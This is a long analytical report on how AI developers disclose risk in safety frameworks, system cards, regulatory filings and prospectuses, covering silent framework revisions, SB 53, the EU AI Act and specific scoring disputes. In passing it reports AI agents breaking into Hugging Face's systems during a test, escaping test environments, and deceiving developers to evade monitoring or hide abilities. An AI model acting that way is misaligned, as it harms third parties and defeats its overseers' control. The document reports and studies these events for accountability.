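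On the lenient reading the difference almost disappears, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings silent. The gap on the strict reading comes from partial announcements, which account for 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. In these cases, developers mentioned the area that had changed but didn't make clear whether the commitment had become looser or stricter. Before Google DeepMind's 2025 revision, for example, one of its thresholds covered AI that could substantially speed up AI research, "e.g. 2x" compared with 2020–2024. The new threshold covers only AI that has already done so, and it has no number. Google's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened".

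Zhu thinks this pattern fits decoupling better than structural secrecy, but does not infer that anyone meant to mislead. The people who write changelogs may be more enthusiastic about the new commitments. Omissions from changelogs did not become less common after California began requiring developers to justify revisions in January 2026.

The rate also gives every change the same weight. In 2026, Anthropic announced that it was dropping its promise to pause development unilaterally, a change arguably more important than dozens of the silent ones combined.

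### How far to trust the silent revision rate

Only Zhu and language models judged the changes. Anthropic's Claude did much of the first pass and then repeated it three times. Zhu, who had designed the rules and held the hypothesis, settled the disputed cases. Two other Claude models then judged a sample of 50. They agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material, but much less about which the developer had announced. Agreement on that second question was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions.

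After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell from 67% to 64% and the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, mostly because 80 changes moved from silent to partly announced. It is fairly safe to conclude that developers fail to spell out most of their changes, but how many they don't mention at all is much less certain.

Using Claude is awkward because Anthropic wrote two of the eight revisions, and those two contain 165 of the 392 changes. Without them, the strict rate would be 66% and the lenient rate 35%, so any leniency towards Anthropic can't have produced the main result. But Anthropic's rates, 62% and 24%, are a little lower than the other companies', and this check can't rule out that Claude judged those companies more harshly. Zhu has released the sample and instructions, so independent human coders could test this.

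The study also has no comparison group, so it is unclear whether 64% is high for a company policy. Zhu did not measure, for example, how well banks explain changes to their terms. Because the collection excludes system cards, the rate can't be used to estimate how often developers change or misdescribe them.

### Replaced, late and missing documents

Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file without changing its version number. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected surname or link. But in early 2025 Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a copy that no longer covered models that only match the most capable ones available. The new copy also changed the condition for withholding a model from release, but was still labelled version 1.1.

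In August 2025 xAI removed "AISI", a common abbreviation for a government AI safety institute, from the organisations it credited with helping to choose topics for its biological-weapons filter. Zhu did not count this as a material change because no commitment changed. But anyone who trusted the filter because a government body had helped with it would want to know about the removal.

Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions of the framework it keeps for Californian and European rules. Its list of changes is still available, so readers can see what Anthropic says it changed but can't check it against the earlier versions. Anthropic was more open about its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, as it recorded the corrections it made.

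Cards have also appeared late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an experimental model and published a short card in April. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), a fuller report is dated 27 June, and some companies had published no report at all for their flagship models. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card and published one in August. A delay means that people are using the model before they can read the developer's account of its dangers. It doesn't show that the results were bad, because the company may not have finished the tests or the writing.

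Chae and colleagues found that by January 2026 few popular downloadable models lacked a card. But a model that is only used inside the company may not have one, like the unreleased model in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

### What transparency scores measure

The first studies surveyed ordinary model cards. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 of them and, according to Zhu's summary, found that developers filled in the template very unevenly. Chae and colleagues cite that survey, among others, to support their point that sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional and often thin. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared model cards with guidelines on ethical AI and found that developers almost always stated what a model was for, less often discussed its limitations, and never discussed trade-offs such as usefulness against privacy.

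The Foundation Model Transparency Index assesses companies rather than individual system cards. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies out of 100 on whether they had disclosed particular facts about their flagship model and its use, such as the main public sources of training data. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon were in the middle.

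The fall from 58 to 40 is hard to interpret. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions that the researchers changed the indicators in 2025. They also added new companies, including xAI, and had to collect the information themselves for six companies. In 2024, every company had filled in a report for the index, often with facts it had never published, which raised the scores. Companies that prepare their own reports still score considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort companies put into taking part.

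Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and a few new questions are unlikely to explain a drop that large.

Only part of the index concerns danger. Thirty-four of its indicators cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, which matter for copyright and the environment but are little help in judging whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish the results of risk tests but give little detail about their methods. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

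The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, assesses safety more directly by giving companies letter grades. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company got more than a C+ in the institute's latest index. The institute's evaluators concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments, the same direction of change that Zhu found.

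### Scoring reports on dangerous capabilities

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a narrower standard and more useful for judging a system card. It sets out what a developer should report about a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) on chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria cover details such as which version of the model the developer tested, how it brought out the model's full ability, how human experts did on the same test, and what result would have changed the conclusion. Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

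The designers wanted a standard that companies could meet only through informative reporting. They also let a developer leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it shows them to an independent body that vouches for them. Five people scored two reports with a draft of the standard, and the designers clarified the wording where needed.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored each criterion independently, and the whole group then settled any differences. They sent their scores to the companies for comment.

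For 16 of the 23 criteria, the researchers found at least one report that met the criterion in full or in part for at least one test. For any single test, though, a report generally met far fewer. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 criteria for a single test, and Google met at most 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. None of the companies met the other seven criteria. They gave no sample questions and no full account of elicitation, and they did not state concretely what would have proved their conclusions wrong.

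These were among the most detailed reports of their time, so the average report was probably worse. The companies wrote them before the standard existed, and the much longer cards of 2026 may be better.

Some of the missing facts would have changed how a reader saw the results. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with those of earlier Gemini models, which made the results look like steady progress. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and might have equalled them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison is imperfect. Readers of the original report could not have told that the model performed at about expert level.

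### Missing test conditions

*EvalCards* (2025) reviewed four existing kinds of document, including model cards, and concluded that none fully met the needs of readers who want to know how a developer evaluated a general-purpose model. A separate project, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, taken from leaderboards, testing software and contributors. It checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

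When reports of the same measurement were grouped together, 96.5% of the results were missing at least one basic setting. On tests of models acting as agents, two of the settings were always missing. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

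That zero may partly result from how the researchers collected the data. If a developer gives the temperature in an appendix to its system card and the database holds only the score, the setting will count as missing. The figures describe only the part of the public record that a reader can easily search.

Reuel and colleagues also found that only one party had reported the result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Where several had, the rate of disagreement depended on which results were compared. Scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of all combinations with more than one reporting party, but in 94 of the 181 groups (52%) where different organisations had reported on the same measure. Such a difference doesn't show who was wrong, because the organisations may have used different settings. They seldom publish their settings, so outsiders often can't check whether they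 did.

### Why a complete card can still be wrong

All these scores measure what a developer disclosed. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out that a good model can score poorly on the transparency index and a bad one can score well. The same is true of safety assessments.

The honest card in the earlier example understated a model's hacking ability because the tests were weak. That card could still score very well on a checklist by stating the exact model version, the number of tasks and attempts, the tools and the margin of error, even though it was badly wrong about the danger. A vague card that called the same model dangerous would have scored worse, despite being closer to the truth.

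OpenAI's report on o3 described a virology test accurately but left readers with the wrong impression of the model. On this test of practical virology, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no better. OpenAI disclosed that it had used a version with one correct answer per question. The test's makers later ran both models on a harder version, in which the model has to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier version had probably hidden the improvement. The test's makers published their recommendation to use the harder version only after OpenAI's report had appeared, so there is no reason to suspect OpenAI of hiding anything.

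Critics of reporting standards worry about "safetywashing", in which a company uses the appearance of safety work to improve its reputation. Chae and colleagues discuss this objection to their own proposal, a standard safety card for downloadable models. They cite Richard Ren and colleagues, who in 2024 used the word for misrepresenting gains in general ability as progress on safety. A standard could make the problem worse, because a company can fill in every field of a checklist with bland but true statements and then advertise its high score.

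One response is to ask developers for facts that are hard to fake. Chae and colleagues want developers to report the tests they ran and the failures they saw instead of broad warnings. STREAM was likewise designed to rule out superficial compliance. Reuel and colleagues took a different approach. Their site shows readers what is missing but gives no grades, so companies have no score to advertise.

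These replies partly address the problem of empty statements, but they do much less to address the selective choice of tests. A company can describe five reassuring tests in full detail and leave out a sixth. A checklist applied to the reported tests won't reveal the omission, just as doctors couldn't learn about unpublished antidepressant trials from a well-written article about a published one.

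Completeness makes mistakes easier to find. The test's makers could explain why o3 seemed no better because OpenAI had stated which version it used. A company that expects outsiders to check its work also has more reason to be careful. But none of these studies tested whether more complete cards are more accurate. Researchers could test this by scoring a few dozen cards for completeness on the day of release and comparing the scores a year later with what outside testers and real incidents had shown about the same models.

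## Filings for regulators and investors compared with system cards

A company that publishes a system card may also have to describe its risks to regulators and investors, and readers can check the card against that description.

Outsiders can seldom compare system cards with safety filings, because regulators keep most of the filings confidential. But outsiders can read what a company tells investors, and they can learn from the relevant laws which other records exist, who holds them, and what a developer risks by misleading each reader.

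### What developers must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

California's law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Much of a typical system card, such as the chapters on general capabilities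 and the model's welfare, therefore goes beyond what the law requires.

The law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law lists ten subjects for the framework, including risk thresholds, outside assessment and internal use, but lets the developer decide what to promise on each.

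When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card. Release means making the model available to a third party other than an outside evaluator, so the developer doesn't have to publish these summaries for a model that only its own staff use.

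The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of these rules. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act sets general duties. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) covers the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". A company that signs it gives the EU's AI Office a detailed model report by the time of release, and publishes a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk. In California, by contrast, the public document is the main account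 of a released model's risk.

SB 53 makes a company's own framework enforceable, so it matters which document contains a promise. If Anthropic broke a promise that is in its Responsible Scaling Policy but not in its compliance framework, it might not face the penalty for violating a framework. The law's ban on misleading statements could still apply to what Anthropic had said about the promise.

### What they must file in confidence

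Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office. Companies submit both through a confidential portal on the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. New York will require similar filings from 2027.

| | California | New York | European Union |
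|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from internal use | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | The same, but the regulator must agree to any other schedule | Description of internal use within the model report |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
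| False or misleading statements | Unlawful, unless made in good faith and reasonable | The same | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to formal requests |
| Unredacted material | Developer keeps it for five years | The same | AI Office receives the model report unredacted |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

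Both states also give developers 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The California bill was originally stricter. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosure rules and replaced them with confidential summaries. Lawmakers also added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

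They also narrowed the definition of an incident. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53, three involve death, injury or actual catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring it out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. An attack like this could do real damage to another company without clearly fitting any of the four categories.

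The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that is still investigating could argue that it hasn't discovered one yet. New York's 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Neither deadline applies to telling the public. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, AI companies have often disclosed cases of agents escaping their test environments weeks or months later, sometimes only after outside researchers found them. The companies may have told a regulator sooner.

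Both states let a developer remove material from its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted original for five years. An investigator could then check whether the developer had removed a trade secret or an embarrassing result. But the five-year rule applies only to redacted material, not to test logs, early drafts or results that the developer left out of the document from the start.

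The good-faith exception roughly separates knowledge gaps from reporting gaps. A developer that tested sensibly but still underestimated a danger has a defence, while one whose executives accepted a worrying memo and then published the opposite would struggle to claim good faith. Structural secrecy is a harder case, because executives who never received a tester's warning may have acted in good faith. A court would have to decide whether it was reasonable for the company not to know what its own tester knew.

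### What each reader sees

| Reader | Receives | Does not routinely receive |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Safety framework and system card, with redactions | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | The public documents, incident reports and internal-use summaries | The full assessments behind the summaries |
| New York's new AI office, from 2027 | The same, plus details of the developer's ownership | The full assessments |
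| EU AI Office | Model reports, incident reports and answers to its questions | Drafts, internal disagreements and the reasons for stopping a test |
| Investors | A prospectus on the business, its finances and its risks | All the confidential filings |

Only officials can compare a confidential filing with a system card, and in California few officials have access to the filings. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff who need them. SB 53 explicitly allows the office to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and other agencies, but it has no such provision for sharing the summaries, even with the Attorney General, who alone can sue for a violation. New York avoids this problem by requiring its regulator to consider sending both incident reports and summaries to the state's attorney general.

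The public sees even less. Both states exempt the filings from public-records requests. Even the incident reports that California's lawmakers see may have passages removed as trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report with combined, anonymous information on incidents. Readers will learn how many incidents developers reported, but they probably won't be able to match an incident to a particular system card.

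### What regulators can check

SB 53 does not give California the power to test a model or demand the assessment behind a summary, and it does not require an outside audit. The Office of Emergency Services can check whether a quarterly summary contradicts the previous one or the company's published system card, but this comparison won't reveal a mistake in the internal assessment behind all three.

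The AI Office has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, and that it is building secure test environments so it doesn't have to rely on what developers say.

The office used the first of these powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which seems to be the day Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, confirmed them. In one set of requests, the office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent another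 set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

The companies answered the questions on safety, and on 6 November the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. In an interview covered by ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies' incident reports had not given the Commission an overall picture and that it had learned of some cases from the press. It therefore wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which cases had occurred in Europe.

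Her remarks are the best public evidence so far of how well the filings work, and they suggest both kinds of gap. If the press knew of an incident before the regulator did, the company may have reported it late or decided that it didn't have to. Virkkunen also said that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and a filing can't include an incident that the developer missed. She did not accuse either company of breaking the law, and the Commission has not published the reports or the answers.

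The European rules may also have a gap in covering internal deployment. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the AI Act's duties apply to models a company places on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so whether the duties applied to them is open to interpretation. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*, a blog post by Goryachev (2026), reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to extend the law to the monitoring of models during training and evaluation.

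Even a regulator with every document may miss the decisions that shaped them. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that a developer has to decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that the rules don't require it to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices for developers to fill in, which wouldn't dictate what they choose. With such a list, the team in the earlier example might have had to write down why it didn't rerun a hacking test that crashed in a third of the attempts.

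On 16 November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The suit may not concern the company's filings. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of SB 53. Those laws let the state challenge what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards.

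### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, claimed that OpenAI had not followed its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

That framework sorts models by how dangerous their capabilities are and lists safeguards for each level. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called the model "the first launch we are treating as High capability in the Cybersecurity domain" and said it was "activating the associated safeguards". The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out.

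OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about which safeguards the framework requires for models with High cyber capability. The framework includes protections against misalignment for models that a company uses internally on a large scale. According to Fortune (2026), these are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or otherwise works against them. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring these protections for any model with High cyber capability, and said that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

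OpenAI replied that this reading was wrong, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company had tried to clarify the wording in the system card. There, OpenAI wrote that the extra safeguards were needed only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

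Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own, and that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release.

OpenAI applied different standards of proof to the two capabilities. It treated the model as dangerous at hacking because it could not rule that danger out, but it treated the safeguards as unnecessary because the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy and relied on indirect tests. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, it might have had to apply the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

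The legal answer may depend on which rule a court applies. The good-faith exception covers only false or misleading statements. If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably believed its reading, its statements about compliance would be lawful even if the reading was wrong. But SB 53 separately requires a large developer to comply with its framework, with no good-faith exception, so a court would have to decide what the framework meant. If the autonomy condition was really a new rule, OpenAI would also have had to publish a modified framework with a justification. Zhu's study of silent revisions shows how easily such changes go unnoticed.

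The dispute is weak evidence of a reporting gap, since OpenAI stated its interpretation in the card and says its internal experts reached the same conclusion. It is better evidence that "complied with our framework" can mean less than readers assume, because a company that writes the rule, interprets it and judges its own compliance can make the statement true by reading the rule narrowly. The Safety Advisory Group's dated records would show whether OpenAI used the autonomy condition to make the decision or cited it only after someone noticed that the safeguards were missing.

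The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the case as part of a wider pattern of companies setting commitments aside to release models. After the Hugging Face attack in July, experts again asked whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

### Do developers have reason to mislead?

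Readers depend most on a developer's word for information about internal deployment. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what a report on internal use should contain. They propose questions about what the models can do, what staff use them for, what safeguards are in place and how the company governs internal use.

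The researchers include models that are also on sale, provided that the company uses them for sensitive internal work such as AI research, evaluations or producing training data. A report limited to secret models would miss much of this work. They give priority to four questions, which they think would reveal a lot at little cost to the company:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor, and how would it respond?
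- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the process for training its leading models does a human expert review, and how?

The answer to the last question would be a number that an auditor could check against the company's records. Charnock and colleagues recommend a report after every significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details. They prefer regular reports to a section in each system card because a card for one release may omit internal work unrelated to that model.

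They also argue that developers face "only weak incentives to mislead" in these reports. SB 53 makes companies publish how they assess and reduce the risks of internal use. If a safety claim later turns out to be false, regulators and others can use that published record against the company.

Charnock and colleagues themselves make many of the arguments against this view. They acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside the company can check its account. Companies have a reason to play down weaknesses in their safeguards, because evidence of them could damage their reputations. Charnock and colleagues also warn that pressure to publish may discourage companies from examining their own practices closely.

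Published documents are also limited evidence of risk. A framework describes how a company plans to assess risk, but not what the assessment found. To expose a misleading summary, an investigator would need the test results and memos behind it. A regulator might never know to ask for them unless someone inside the company comes forward, which SB 53 gives some employees legal protection to do.

The state penalties are too small to make much difference. Anthropic's revenue was $35 billion in the year to September 2026, so California's maximum fine for one violation equals about 15 minutes of revenue, and New York's higher maximum about 45 minutes. A European fine of 3% of revenue would be about $1 billion.

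Suppose, using invented figures, that describing a danger frankly would delay a product and cost the developer $100 million, and that a misleading account has a 10% chance of being discovered. Misleading the regulator would then lose the company money on average only if discovery cost it more than $1 billion. A $1 million fine is a thousandth of that, so nearly all the deterrence would have to come from elsewhere, such as lost customers, staff resignations, lawsuits or European fines. If the deception were discovered, these could well add up to more than $1 billion for a company whose business depends on trust.

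The argument that companies have little incentive to mislead is therefore more convincing for plain lies, which many employees could expose, than for omitted doubts or tests that the company never ran. Outside access changes a company's incentives more than a higher fine would. Charnock and colleagues note that, since they submitted their paper, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of this risk.

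### Anthropic's prospectus and its system card

In October 2026, Anthropic made public a draft prospectus for selling shares, known as an S-1 after the US form. It had published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 about a month earlier, so readers might expect the two documents to describe the danger similarly.

But securities law gives the prospectus a different purpose. A company selling shares must describe the main risks of the investment. If the prospectus misstates or omits an important fact, people who bought the shares can sue without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. It is much harder for them to sue over a risk that the company listed, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of, however remote.

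A company publishes a system card for a product it has already decided to release. It has to explain in the card why the remaining risk is acceptable, and if it had concluded otherwise, it probably would not have released the product or published a card. An honest company could therefore give investors a long list of possible disasters and tell customers that the remaining risk is acceptable, while holding the same view of the risk in both documents.

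Anthropic's Opus 5.5 card and its prospectus differ in tone about misalignment, but the difference proves little. In the card, Anthropic concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment remains low. The prospectus has what the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, calls "a sprawling list of risk factors", including possible blackmail by uncontrolled models. Both can be accurate, because a list of risk factors can include low risks, and the card covers one model with its present safeguards, while investors also need to consider models that Anthropic has yet to build. Any AI company could print such a warning whatever its staff believed, so it should hardly change a reader's estimate of the danger.

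Anthropic tells investors that it is uncertain how it will prevent its models from causing harm, which is also consistent with the system card. A stricter test is whether a filing describes a risk as merely possible when it has already happened. US courts have let investors sue companies for this. Anthropic had already disclosed the lapse in its biological-weapon filters in its August risk report. If a prospectus warned only that safeguards "may" fail, it would be less candid than that report, no matter how pessimistic it sounded.

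A similar test would work for evaluation awareness, which is a problem for the business as well as for safety. If a company told investors that its tests might not predict how its models behave, but relied on the same tests in a system card without discounting them, it would be giving two different accounts of how strong those tests are as evidence. That inconsistency would be much better evidence of a reporting gap than a difference in vocabulary.

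The two kinds of document differ most clearly on the pace of development. In its system cards, Anthropic treats the automation of AI research as a possible source of catastrophic risk, but in its prospectus, according to thezvi, it presents this automation as its core business plan. Anthropic calls it "closing the loop", with AI systems helping to build their successors, and claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. It will admit embedded evaluators even if other developers don't, but it won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

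These statements are compatible, since a company can believe that a technology is dangerous and that it must build it anyway. But the prospectus helps explain the pressure on whoever decides whether a model is safe enough. Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of those contracts. A long delay for safety reasons would leave it paying for computers while earning less from its products. thezvi also finds in the prospectus that the founders, voting together with employees, can overrule the trust that Anthropic set up to help govern the company, which matters to anyone who expects the trust to stop a risky release.

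Companies have a legal incentive to list risks in a prospectus, but thezvi's main complaint about Anthropic's is that the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. He writes that Anthropic mentions existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He also thinks it plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety.

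Both incentives could shape the same document. Listing a risk protects Anthropic in court, while describing it in bland, familiar language avoids frightening buyers. A reader who counted the risk factors would find the prospectus thorough but might learn little about how seriously the company takes the worst of them.

thezvi's criticism would be evidence of a reporting gap only if Anthropic's decision-makers were more worried than the prospectus suggests. He takes seriously the possibility that AI will kill everyone, so he would think the prospectus played down the danger even if it accurately reflected a more relaxed view inside Anthropic. The material that staff gave the board before it approved the prospectus would be better evidence of how worried the decision-makers were than the wording of either public document.

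## How test results become published claims, and what outside testers found

Most of the important claims in a system card start as test results. Before publishing a claim, the developer's staff decide what to test, how hard to push the model, how to score its answers and what the score means. Readers can see only some of these decisions, and any of them can hide a problem.

### One biology result, step by step

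OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) gives enough detail to trace one result most of the way from test to published claim. OpenAI wanted to know whether Astra could help a novice make a known biological weapon, which nobody can safely test directly. Its staff assumed that a novice's main obstacles include laboratory skill, especially the kind people learn by doing experiments and rarely write down. As a substitute for a direct test, they worked with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to write 60 multiple-choice questions about such skills.

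If the real obstacle is something else, such as getting hold of materials, readers learn little about the danger from a score on these questions. They can judge the assumption because OpenAI states it, but they can't see which other tests the company considered and rejected. OpenAI has never published the questions, which keeps them out of training data but also prevents outsiders from checking them or repeating the test.

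Staff then pick a version of the model and decide how much effort to put into elicitation. OpenAI tried several kinds of prompts and tools, and it calls the resulting scores a lower bound because further training or longer attempts might bring out more ability. Readers can't easily judge how hard the company tried, and set-up errors are even harder to spot. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test. Outsiders could in principle have caught that mistake, since the health questions are public, but they could not have caught a similar one in the biology test.

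Scoring made the biggest difference. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, and the model refused or only partly answered many of the questions. Its published scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or partial answers, and 6 wrong ones. Staff could score this in three ways:

- 63% (38 of 60), if refusals count as wrong;
- 86% (38 of 44), if staff leave the refusals out;
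- 90% (54 of 60), if refusals count as correct.

Astra falls below the 80% threshold on the first method and above it on the other two. OpenAI published the 63% and the 90%, and based its conclusion on the 90%, the most cautious choice. If it had published only the 63%, readers would have thought Astra fell well short of the experts.

The cautious method makes adjusted scores hard to compare from one card to the next. Astra refused more often than earlier models did, which raises its adjusted scores even where its knowledge hasn't changed. OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in some scores to these refusals. A reader comparing the scores could easily mistake better safety training for greater danger.

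A threshold also depends on whom the developer compares the model with. The 80% is the score of a group of experts when their most common answer to each question is used. On a separate virology test, OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly the score that the top fifth of 36 virologists reached. Astra scored 56%, even with refusals counted as wrong. On a test of laboratory protocols, the threshold was 54%, based on 19 scientists with doctorates. Astra scored 41%, or 45% with refusals counted as correct.

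Astra scored above the threshold on three of OpenAI's four tests at this level, though the company thinks two of them may have become too easy to be useful. OpenAI decided to treat Astra as having "High" capability in biology as a precaution.

OpenAI's reasoning about the next level, "Critical", is weaker. A model reaches that level if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the work without human help. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four current tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. But test results give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a low score cannot show that it lacks an ability. Even if a test is perfectly designed, a model that fails all 30 independent attempts could still have a true success rate of about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A developer that rules out a capability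 has usually established only that its staff did not find it with the effort they made.

It is much easier to show that a model has a capability than to show that it lacks one, because failures on other tasks don't cancel out a success. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity after the model found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them into a working attack.

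The last step is writing the card. In its opening summary, OpenAI states that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", an earlier model. On 9 September, six days after the release, the company expanded its explanation of this evidence's limits, adding that a test without failures does not prove the model reliable in other settings. It also removed a chart to "reduce confusion". People who read the card on release day therefore saw the claim with fewer of its limits. OpenAI listed the edits in a change log, so later readers can see that the text changed. But no log covers the period before publication, when people may have softened a sentence, objected to it or approved it over someone's objection.

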